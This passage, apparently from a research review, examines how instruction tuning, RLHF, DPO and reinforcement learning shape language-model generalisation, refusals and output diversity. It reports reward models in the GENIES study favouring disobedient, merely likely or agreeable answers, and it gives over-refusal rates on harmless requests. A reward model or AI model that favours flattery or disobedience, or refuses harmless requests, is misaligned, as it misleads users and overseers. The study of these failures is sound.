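Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining text. They offer no such assurance for Llama 2.

They also ruled out two simpler explanations. The markers before each turn contained the words "user" and "assistant", which might have hinted at a conversation, but the win rate was still 41.8% when the letters A and B replaced those words. Some LIMA responses begin by restating the question, which could have taught the model how questions and answers fit together, but OLMo's win rate was still 43.3% after the 99 responses that did so were rewritten.

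If tuning did not teach the models which response fits which request, they must have learned it in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by taking an instruction $x$, its own response $y$ and the response $y'$ to a different instruction, and checking whether

$$\pi(y \mid x) > \pi(y' \mid x)$$

Base Llama 2 ranked the right response higher 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version and 50% for guessing. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% for the base model and 74.3% for the instruction-tuned version.

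A base model can pass this test and still not answer anyone. Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe, and the base model gives these probabilities (invented for the example) to three ways of continuing:

| Continuation | Before tuning | After response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a cake recipe | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| A tiramisu recipe | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Advice on planting trees | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-9}$ |

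Before tuning, the model assigns a higher probability to another request than to either answer, the recipe or the advice on trees. In this example, response tuning makes anything that looks like an answer a billion times more probable, whatever its subject. The recipe therefore becomes more probable than the request, and it remains more probable than the advice on trees because it already was before tuning.

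The ranking test is fairly easy, since the wrong response is usually about a different subject. It shows that base models can recognise a relevant answer, but not that they can tell a good answer from a mediocre one. The test also compares the probabilities of whole responses, which fall with length, so a long correct response can rank below a short irrelevant one.

### Human ratings and refusals

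The win rates are based on a language model's judgements, which can favour style over substance, so human ratings from a parallel study are useful. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tuned four base models on only the responses from three datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA. Human raters accepted 87–97% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B after this response tuning, depending on the dataset, compared with 93–99% after ordinary instruction tuning and about 5% with no tuning. When raters compared the two tuned versions directly, they called most pairs a tie. When they preferred the instruction-tuned model, its answer was often in a format better suited to the request.

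An and colleagues also asked whether a model could learn when to refuse without any examples of harmful requests. They mixed up to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses. The refusals usually gave a reason, for instance that the assistant cannot help with violence towards animals. For comparison, they tuned other copies on the same responses together with the requests. Averaged over the three datasets, their results with 500 refusals were:

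| Base model | Harmful requests refused: responses only, no refusals added | Responses only | Requests and responses | Harmless requests refused: responses only | Requests and responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 75% | 88% | 23% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 73% | 87% | 25% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27% | 52% | 82% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 43% | 82% | 8% | 13% |

The harmless requests were worded like harmful ones, so a model that just refused more often, or reacted to alarming words, would have refused many of them too. All four models refused harmful requests much more often than the harmless ones, so they must have connected a reason such as "violence towards animals" with requests that were not in the tuning data.

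Still, refusing depended more on the paired requests than ordinary helpfulness did. After response tuning, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B scored at least 30 points lower on refusals than the copies tuned on requests and responses, even though raters accepted 89–96% of Mistral's ordinary answers. A base model may be better at identifying what answers a question than what an assistant should decline to answer, which would fit Leike's observation that refusals generalise less readily than instruction following.

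### Tuning on one kind of task

Response tuning still trains the model on a varied set of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues next removed that variety by tuning models on a single task, this time with the requests included. One might expect a model tuned only on poems to write poems whatever the request, or to produce nonsense.

| Tuning data | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
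|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes from the name of the dish | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

These win rates are again measured against the model tuned on the full LIMA data. They are well below those for response tuning, but most are far above the base models'. When asked how US states got their names, the models tuned on poems or mathematics answered in ordinary prose.

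Hewitt and colleagues used embeddings to measure how closely each request resembled the mathematics problems. When the resemblance was very strong, the mathematics model set out its working in the notation of its training data. It answered most other requests normally, except that these answers often ended with four hash signs and a number, which is how the training data marked the solution to a problem.

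The chess model was the exception, answering almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because chess games start in few ways, many of them with the same move. The model could learn to begin every response with that move, and the natural continuation is then more chess. Tuning on a narrow task therefore does not always produce general instruction following.

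Hewitt and colleagues advise companies to test a model tuned for one purpose as if it were a general chatbot, because it may act like one when a user asks for something else.

### Three hand-written rules

If such different kinds of tuning all produce instruction following, the required change may be simple. Lin and colleagues found, as the previous section described, that a base model would have chosen most of the same tokens as a tuned model, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the change simple. A weak chess program might play the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and it could still be very hard to specify which moves to change and how.

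They therefore tried to write the change by hand. Their program gives every token a score, based on three rules:

1. The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily, from 0 at the start to 15 after 250 tokens.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed bonus or penalty. The penalties apply to formatting marks and to words such as "I" and "should", which the base model often used when declining to answer for no good reason. Exclamation marks, line breaks and list symbols get a small bonus.
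3. Any token that has already appeared loses 1.5 points.

The scores become a probability distribution, $p_{\text{rules}}$, which the researchers multiply by the base model's own:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ rescales the weights so that they sum to one. A score of $s$ multiplies a token's weight by $e^s$ before the rescaling.

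Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the question is how US states got their names. The scores below are from the real program, while the base probabilities are invented:

| Next token | Base probability | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket that opens a formatting mark | 0.50 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| I | 0.30 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
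| Many | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.71 |
| End of response | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.24 |

The base model alone would most likely write a bracket and then imitate the format of the prompt, but with the rules it starts a sentence with "Many". The rules only remove the two most likely ways of not answering. They contain nothing about states or names, so the content of the answer comes from the base model.

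The rule about endings takes effect later. After 100 tokens, the end token's score is 6, which multiplies its weight by about 400. If the base model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 and its most likely word 0.5, their weights are then almost equal. If that word has already appeared, the third rule cuts its weight to less than a quarter of its previous value, and the response ends.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version, about the same as the best result from tuning Llama on a single task. Removing any one of the three rules reduced the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

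A win rate of 24.4% is well below the 50% that would indicate equality. Hewitt and colleagues published three responses without selecting them for quality, and judged only one of them really good. They also adjusted the rules by hand for this model, using a separate set of 56 instructions. In the blog post, Hewitt doubts that tuning on a single task teaches a model these particular rules. The experiment shows only that a simple change can be enough to get relevant answers from a base model.

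### Format or an existing ability

One reading of these studies is that tuning teaches a model only the format of an answer. Kung and Peng's results with very little tuning data support this reading, as does *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025). It found that instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten cases but did not reliably make models less sensitive to the style of the answer labels. The models did better with numbers than with letters or Roman numerals, although the labels meant the same thing.

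The other reading is that base models can already work out what a request calls for, and tuning switches this ability on. This explains the free-form results better, because a model cannot learn from the format of a poem how US states got their names, or that a question about those names calls for an explanation. The two readings are compatible if changing the format switches the ability on, as it did with the hand-written rules.

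*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found a similar pattern in models' ability to keep track of where things are as they move during a story. Instruction tuning helped OLMo 2 models express what they could already track. It raised their scores on open-ended questions by up to 52.4 percentage points, but brought no improvement on an implicit measure of the same skill, where the score of the smallest model mentioned fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

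Both readings are a problem for the claim that tuning extends generalisation. If tuning supplies only a format, a base model should do as well as a tuned one when something else supplies the format, such as a restriction to valid answers. If tuning activates an existing ability, a prompt might do the same. An and colleagues tested this with URIAL, Lin and colleagues' prompt of fixed examples. When they deleted the example questions and kept only the answers, the base models scored about as well as with the full prompt. FLAN's better scores on held-out tasks therefore do not show that tuning extended the model's generalisation.

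These experiments don't show the opposite either. Models tuned on complete examples consistently beat those tuned on responses alone, and for some models the difference in refusals was large. Whether a better prompt could close these gaps is unknown. All of the experiments used supervised tuning, mostly on models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so they don't show what RLHF adds.

If the second reading is right, the overlap claim is false for tuning data. Response-only tuning data contains no instructions that a new request could resemble, and a request for a biography shares little wording with the poem titles used in poetry tuning. Yet models tuned in either way gave relevant answers. A sceptic can still point to the pretraining text, which contains many questions followed by answers. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a recipe request is out of distribution for a model's poetry tuning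 but not for its pretraining, so their results do not refute the coverage claim.

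## RLHF and supervised tuning on unfamiliar inputs

The experiments that altered or removed instructions used only supervised tuning. Chat models usually go through RLHF as well, which might generalise differently because it trains a model on responses the model writes itself. To compare the two, researchers tune one base model both ways, then test each version on inputs from the same source as the tuning data and on inputs from elsewhere. In these comparisons, out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are those that differ from the tuning data, though pretraining will have covered most of their subjects.

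### Three measures of generalisation

In most of these tests, a judge (often another language model) compares a model's answer with a reference answer. The win rate is the percentage of inputs for which the judge prefers the model's answer. Researchers then use three measures:

- **OOD score:** the win rate on unfamiliar inputs.
- **Generalisation gap:** the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones.
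- **Change in head-to-head win rate:** how much more or less often one model beats another directly when the inputs become unfamiliar.

The measures can disagree, as in this example with invented numbers:

| | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A against the reference | 70% | 50% | Gap of 20 points |
| Model B against the reference | 45% | 40% | Gap of 5 points |
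| Model A against model B | 75% | 65% | A's lead shrinks by 10 points |

Model A is the better choice for answering unfamiliar questions because it has the higher OOD score, even though model B has the smaller gap. A small gap can mean that a model is poor everywhere, and a model that always wrote nonsense would have a gap of zero. The gap also depends on the reference answers. If one test set has better references, every model will seem to lose ability there. Head-to-head comparisons avoid that problem because both models answer the same inputs and the judge needs no reference.

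### From Reddit posts to news, and from one step to several

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) provides the main direct comparison. It studies versions of the base model LLaMA 7B trained with supervised tuning alone or with supervised tuning followed by RLHF. It also tests best-of-16 sampling, in which the supervised model generates 16 answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. This uses the reward model without training the language model further.

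For the summarisation task, the researchers trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For the instruction-following task, they used models that the AlpacaFarm project had already tuned on machine-written instructions. The familiar test used new instructions generated the same way. The easier OOD test, AlpacaEval, drew instructions from several public datasets, and the harder one used instructions with several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. GPT-4 judged the outputs in every test.

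| Shift | Ranking by OOD score | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news | Best-of-16, RLHF, supervised | Similar for all three |
| Generated instructions to AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, supervised | Similar for all three |
| Generated instructions to several steps | RLHF, best-of-16, supervised | Much better for RLHF than for supervised tuning |

RLHF beat supervised tuning on every test set, familiar or not. The gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs was smaller for RLHF only on the hardest shift. RLHF had no such advantage on AlpacaEval, but its win rate in head-to-head comparisons with the supervised model was about 3.5 points higher there than on familiar instructions. The evidence that RLHF gives better answers to unfamiliar inputs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it loses less performance when inputs change.

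The summarisation result is also relevant to the elicitation claim. Best-of-16 can only choose among summaries the supervised model already writes, yet it did better than RLHF on both Reddit posts and news. If one summary in ten is good, a batch of 16 will include at least one good one about 81% of the time. RLHF's gains in summarisation therefore need not involve any ability the supervised model lacked. In instruction following, however, RLHF did better than best-of-16. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the ranking reversed, and they did not test a well-prompted base model, a comparison the extension claim would require.

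They mention two possible reasons for RLHF's better results but tested neither. Supervised tuning shows a model only other writers' text, while RLHF gives it practice at continuing its own, including its mistakes. Supervised tuning may also push a model to state things that conflict with what it learned in pretraining, while RLHF starts from answers the model would give anyway.

Using GPT-4 as the judge is a weak point. To check its judgements, Kirk and colleagues asked people to compare some of the same summaries with the references, using 25 inputs per test set and two people for each comparison. On news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised one 8% of the time. People preferred each of them 30% of the time. The human comparison covers too few articles to refute the result, but it doesn't support RLHF's lead on news.

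Further experiments used OPT, a family of base models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion weights. This time the researchers divided the Reddit posts by length, sentiment or forum, and used a separate reward model as the judge. At the largest size the order was again best-of-16, RLHF, then supervised tuning, and RLHF's gap tended to shrink as the models grew. All of these models are small and old by current standards.

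### A later test with human preferences

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the test of moving from Reddit posts to news with two newer base models and a different judge, GPT-5-nano. They trained on human preferences and ran RLHF with PPO, the algorithm Kirk and colleagues used, and with GRPO, which scores each response relative to the average of a group of responses to the same prompt.

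| Training on Reddit posts | Llama-3.1-8B: Reddit | News | Gap | OLMo-3-7B: Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | 41.8% | 39.1% | 2.6 |
| Supervised tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 |
| RLHF with PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 48.2% | 41.7% | 6.5 |
| RLHF with GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 |

RLHF again had the higher OOD score, by more than 20 points with Llama and by about three or four with OLMo. The gap was less consistent, favouring RLHF with Llama and supervised tuning with OLMo.

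The Llama results also show that the gap can be misleading. PPO has by far the best figure, but partly because its summaries of Reddit posts became worse than those of the supervised model it started from. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this decline in part to forgetting during unstable training. The Llama base model already had a gap of 29 points before any tuning, so a large part of the later gap cannot come from tuning too closely to Reddit.

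In another test, the models learned from answers on an engineering forum and then answered questions from a cooking forum. The gaps were close to zero, but some of the cooking answers read like engineering. Asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model explained how fat runs off a bare pan, smokes and can start a fire. When the researchers told the judge to expect the style of a professional cook, models tuned only on the engineering forum lost three to four points. The original judge had rewarded useful content without penalising the engineering style carried over from the tuning data.

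Training models to refuse cybercrime requests also made their responses to requests about violence safer, but how much depended on the training method. Supervised tuning had little effect on responses about violence, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that refusals did not transfer. RLHF with GRPO also had little effect on them, but it hardly worked on cybercrime itself. Llama's share of safe responses rose only from 38.4% to 43.9% for cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% for violence. KTO, which learns from responses labelled desirable or undesirable, had a much larger effect. Applied directly to the base models with the same cybercrime preferences, it raised the share of safe responses about violence from 32.9% to 70.5% for Llama and from 48.2% to 76.5% for OLMo.

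The gains were even larger when the researchers trained instead on safe responses to violence requests, written by a larger model. Every training method except PPO raised Llama's safety score above 95% on violence and above 99% on cybercrime, which was not in this training data. Refusals can therefore spread from one kind of harm to another, at least when the training succeeds in teaching them. A response counts as safe if an automatic filter doesn't flag it, so the score does not distinguish a thoughtful refusal from an irrelevant reply.

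### The loss of variety

A tuned model could score well on unfamiliar inputs by giving much the same safe kind of answer to everything. Kirk and colleagues therefore measured how varied the summaries were, using 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and three measures:

- **Variety of wording** counts the distinct runs of one to five tokens, with a correction so that short texts gain no advantage.
- **Variety of meaning** is one minus the average cosine similarity between the summaries' embeddings.
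- **Variety of logic** uses a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher score.

After RLHF, LLaMA's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning, while the logical measure hardly changed. The exact figures for the largest OPT model and those from Karouzos and colleagues' Llama model are similar in direction:

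| Measure | OPT-6.7B: supervised | RLHF | Llama-3.1-8B: supervised | RLHF (PPO) | RLHF (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

The two studies scale the logical measure differently, so values in that row can only be compared within a study. OPT is the only model whose logical variety also collapsed.

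Kirk and colleagues then took one summary of each post and measured variety across posts. RLHF reduced this variety much less than it reduced variety among summaries of the same post, and for the largest OPT model the reduction disappeared. The RLHF models had mostly settled on one way to summarise each post, but they still wrote different summaries for different posts, so a single stock answer does not explain their good OOD scores. In instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect this is because the measures suit short texts and RLHF made the answers longer.

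The RLHF objective itself favours this narrowing, because its exact solution multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, with $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. If the reward model reproduces people's preferences perfectly, and a proportion $p$ of people prefer response $A$ to response $B$, the difference in reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The solution then gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

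Suppose two summaries differ by one synonym, the starting model assigns them equal probability, and 55% of people prefer the first. Tuning with $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Kirk and colleagues' main experiments, raises the ratio of 55 to 45 to the 20th power, so the tuned model should choose the first summary 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the problem to $\beta$ controlling both how much the starting model counts and how strongly the tuned model concentrates on the preferred answer.

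Kirk and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 and found that heavier penalties made the summaries of each post less varied and generally worse. By the same formula, a heavier penalty should restore variety, since $\beta = 1$ would leave the choice at 55 to 45. The trained models evidently did not reach the exact solution, and Kirk and colleagues do not explain why heavier penalties reduced variety.

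Supervised tuning can also narrow a model's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3 through tuning and measured how much their answers varied in meaning across 15 tasks. The version that learned from the reasoning of only two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised tuning. The version with broader data lost 38% in that stage, then another 23% in preference training. The last stage, which used checkable rewards, changed little, and the two versions ended with 38% and 34% of the original variety, respectively. The amount of variety RLHF removes therefore depends on how much remains after supervised tuning.

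Some of the variety lost in tuning consists of mistakes. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on one coding test. Tuned models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons of short stories, although their stories had become much more alike.

### What reward models learn

RLHF moves a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so it can extend good behaviour only as far as those scores are accurate. The reward model has to generalise too, because during training it scores responses that no annotator has compared, and in best-of-16 sampling it also scores answers to unfamiliar inputs.

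Kirk and colleagues' reward model lost little accuracy in the move from Reddit posts to news. It picked the summary that people preferred in 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. The news pairs may just have been harder to judge, since the annotators also agreed less often about them (about 66% of the time, against 70%). Best-of-16, which uses the reward model to choose among 16 summaries, had the same performance gap between Reddit and news as the supervised model alone. A reward model that chose badly on news would have widened that gap.

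Results on harder tests are less encouraging. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test sets for reward models, most of them partly or wholly written by ChatGPT. Each item contains an instruction and two responses, one of which follows the instruction better. For each pair, they trained LLaMA-30B on one set and tested it on the other.

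The model often did well. After training on Python programming, it chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. After training on easy visual puzzles, given as text, it reached 75% on much harder ones. Python code and history essays share few words and no subject, so the history result can't be explained by similar wording or content in the tuning data.

Clymer and colleagues then designed tests in which following the instruction conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In a simplified example, the responder is told to name an animal that barks and to avoid capitals, even though using capitals would earn it $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient answer. They also favoured accurate answers when the responder was told to give wrong ones, and favoured common human misconceptions.

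The reward models' mistakes suggest that they favour likely text. A base model without reward training can choose between two responses by picking the one it assigns the higher probability. The trained reward models made the same choice as this rule on 70% of test items and chose the correct answer on only 66%. Good answers are usually also likely text, so favouring likely text could account for much of the success on history. It would fail when the right answer is unusual, such as a deliberately wrong answer that the user has asked for.

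The researchers checked whether the models had learned this preference as a shortcut from the training pairs. If so, models trained on sets where the shortcut worked well should have relied on it more, but the relationship was weak. The researchers suggest instead that tuning picks out features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful, agreeable manner, more easily than the idea of following an instruction, though their evidence for this is also weak. If they are right, pretraining largely determines how a reward model judges unfamiliar cases, which would be consistent with the coverage claim.

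The 15 most difficult shifts became the GENIES benchmark. The best of seven training methods, which reads a judgement from the model's internal activations, scored at or barely above chance on six of these shifts. LLaMA-30B could do the tasks, since ordinary tuning on examples from the test sources brought it to 94% on average, but it failed to transfer what it learned from other examples. Larger models improved on the ordinary shifts but not, on average, on the ones designed to expose mistakes. The benchmark indicates how reward models fail but not how often they fail in practice, since Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 shifts partly because ordinary tuning failed on them.

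### Preference training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends on the prompt but not the response, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives

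$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The language model now acts as its own reward model: its implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the log of how much training has raised that response's probability. Suppose training doubles the probability of a lively frog story and halves that of a dull one. With $\beta = 1$, the model implies that people prefer the lively story 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a more usual setting, the figure is only 53%, so training has to push the two probabilities much further apart to fit a clear preference.

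In Karouzos and colleagues' summarisation test, DPO raised Llama's win rate to 89.9% on Reddit posts and 58.1% on news. The 31.8-point gap between the two was the largest of any method that followed supervised tuning on Reddit posts, but DPO's score on news nearly equalled those of PPO and GRPO. They suggest that DPO keeps reinforcing whatever distinguishes one fixed set of responses, while RLHF continually generates new responses.

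Researchers can also test the implicit reward directly by checking how often it ranks a preferred response above a rejected one. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares it with explicit reward models trained on the same data, using three language models and six collections of human or AI preferences. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of runs on familiar data and in over 90% on unfamiliar data. The differences were modest, with the implicit reward's accuracy dropping by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

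Small differences in ranking can still affect what a model writes. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained a small model with DPO, then trained it for two more rounds on pairs of its own new answers, ranked by a reward model. The final win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one, compared with 10.1% after the first round.

### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

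The two kinds of reward model can start from the same network and use the same data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by working out how a single training step changes the reward of a new response.

An explicit reward model computes $r(x, y) = u \cdot h(x, y)$, where $h(x, y)$ is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, a list of numbers, and $u$ is a list of adjustable weights. To keep the mathematics simple, Razin and colleagues hold the representations fixed. A training step on a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ changes $u$ by a multiple of $h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)$. The reward of a new response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ therefore changes by

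$$\Delta r = c\; h(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) \cdot \big(h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $c$ is a positive number. Suppose the model learns that "Yes" is better than "No". If the representation of "Sure" is close to that of "Yes", its reward rises as well, although the words are different.

An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. A language model gives token $v$ after prompt $x$ the score $U_v \cdot h(x)$, where $U_v$ is that token's own list of weights and $h(x)$ is the model's representation of the prompt, and then rescales the scores into probabilities. When responses are a single token long, the rescaling term cancels from the loss, leaving only the scores of the two tokens in the pair. Training on "Yes" and "No" therefore adjusts $U_{\text{Yes}}$ and $U_{\text{No}}$ but no other token's weights. The rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" stay equal however long training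 lasts, so the model ranks them no better than chance.

With longer responses the effect can be worse than no learning. Suppose the preferred response is "I agree", and after "I" the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.5, "concur" 0.3 and "doubt" 0.2. A step that makes token $b$ more likely changes the log probability of token $a$ in the same position in proportion to

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a = b] - \pi(a) - \pi(b) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

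where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. For "agree" itself, $\rho$ is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.38$. For "concur" it is $0 - 0.3 - 0.5 + 0.38 = -0.42$. The probabilities must sum to one, so raising "agree" takes probability from its synonym. In the same way, lowering a rejected word can raise other words with the same meaning.

Razin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained all the weights. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement, and they trained the reward models to prefer four agreeing responses over four disagreeing ones. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time because they almost always ranked disagreement first.

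With realistic data the picture is less extreme. These accuracies are averages over six language models:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same test with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
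| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed but the meaning or subject stayed similar, as the derivation predicts. They did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, which the derivation does not explain. Implicit rewards are therefore not worse under every kind of shift, although Lin, Seto and colleagues found them weaker under nearly all the shifts they tested.

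A rival explanation was that implicit reward models have a harder task, because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit models recognised correct routes in new networks 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models, but they could not produce any correct routes, so recognising good responses evidently doesn't require the ability to write them.

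The models here depend on the wording of responses, whereas the overlap claim is about inputs. A DPO model that misranks paraphrases may still write good answers to new questions, as its news summaries suggest. Explicit reward models are also sensitive to wording. Those trained on chat lost almost nine points when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, although some of that loss may have occurred because the rewriting changed the responses' quality.

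## Reinforcement learning on checkable problems against supervised tuning

A reward model can score a response wrongly because of its wording. A program that checks whether an arithmetic expression equals 24 largely avoids that problem, and many researchers compare reinforcement learning with supervised tuning on tasks that a program can check.

These results are only indirect evidence about RLHF, because the reward comes from checking the answer and not from a model of human preferences, which would itself have to generalise. But both methods train a model on responses it writes itself, so findings about the effects of doing so may also apply to RLHF.

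### A card game with new rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, gave this research its slogan. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images. In one task, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards, using each once, to make 24. During training, a jack, queen or king counts as 10. At test, the prompt states a new rule, under which they count as 11, 12 and 13. Suppose the cards are a king, a 2, a 3 and a 4. Under the training rule, one solution is

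$$10 + 2 \times (3 + 4) = 24$$

and under the new rule, one solution is

$$13 + 2 \times 4 + 3 = 24$$

A model that still counts the king as 10 fails the test.

The other task is to follow a route through city streets from a description that uses landmarks such as restaurants. In training, the model gives its moves as compass directions. In testing, it has to use relative directions, such as "left" and "slightly right".

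Chu and colleagues also changed the appearance of the tasks while keeping the rules. They trained on black suits and tested on red ones, and trained on routes in New York and tested on routes in cities around the world. In each comparison, they took a model that had already had some supervised tuning on the task and gave it either more supervised tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal computation.

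| What changed at test | Starting model | More supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards given as text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (cards given as images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions (surroundings given as text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions (surroundings given as images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
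| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The figures for new directions are the share of correct steps. Reinforcement learning improved every score, while supervised tuning lowered them all. When the rules changed, though, much of the gap came from the model losing accuracy under supervised tuning. The starting model already chose the right step 80.8% of the time with relative directions. Further supervised tuning almost eliminated that ability, and reinforcement learning raised the score by 11 points. In the card game, reinforcement learning added only about three points, and the model still failed around 85% of the time under the new rule.

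Reinforcement learning also needed a suitable starting model. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses and the checker could not extract an answer to reward. When they started from a model with too much supervised tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule.

Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning also depended on letting the model revise its answers. After each answer, the model received the checker's verdict and could try again. With the same training computation, reinforcement learning raised the card-game score under the new rule by 5.99 points when the model had up to ten checks, but by only 0.48 points when it had one.

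Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, offer an explanation that separates writing a solution from deciding whether to accept it or try again. In reinforcement learning, the reward for the final answer applies equally to both. In supervised tuning, the loss adds up a penalty for every token, so a solution of several hundred tokens outweighs the few tokens that express the decision. In their arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved the decisions more than the solutions. They also cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which the tuned models corrected only 3–5% of their wrong answers, regardless of how many corrections the supervised tuning data contained, which suggests that a model can learn to write phrases such as "Let me recheck" without learning to check its work.

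The mathematics behind this explanation omits some constraints that practical algorithms place on each update. Better decisions also can't help a model that never writes a correct solution, and Zhao and colleagues found that solution quality was the main limit on performance on unfamiliar problems.

### Instructions that never change

Supervised tuning may have failed on the new rules because the old ones never varied. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can fit the examples equally well by using the value in the prompt or by always using 10. Both approaches give the same loss, as did different models in Reizinger and colleagues' artificial language.

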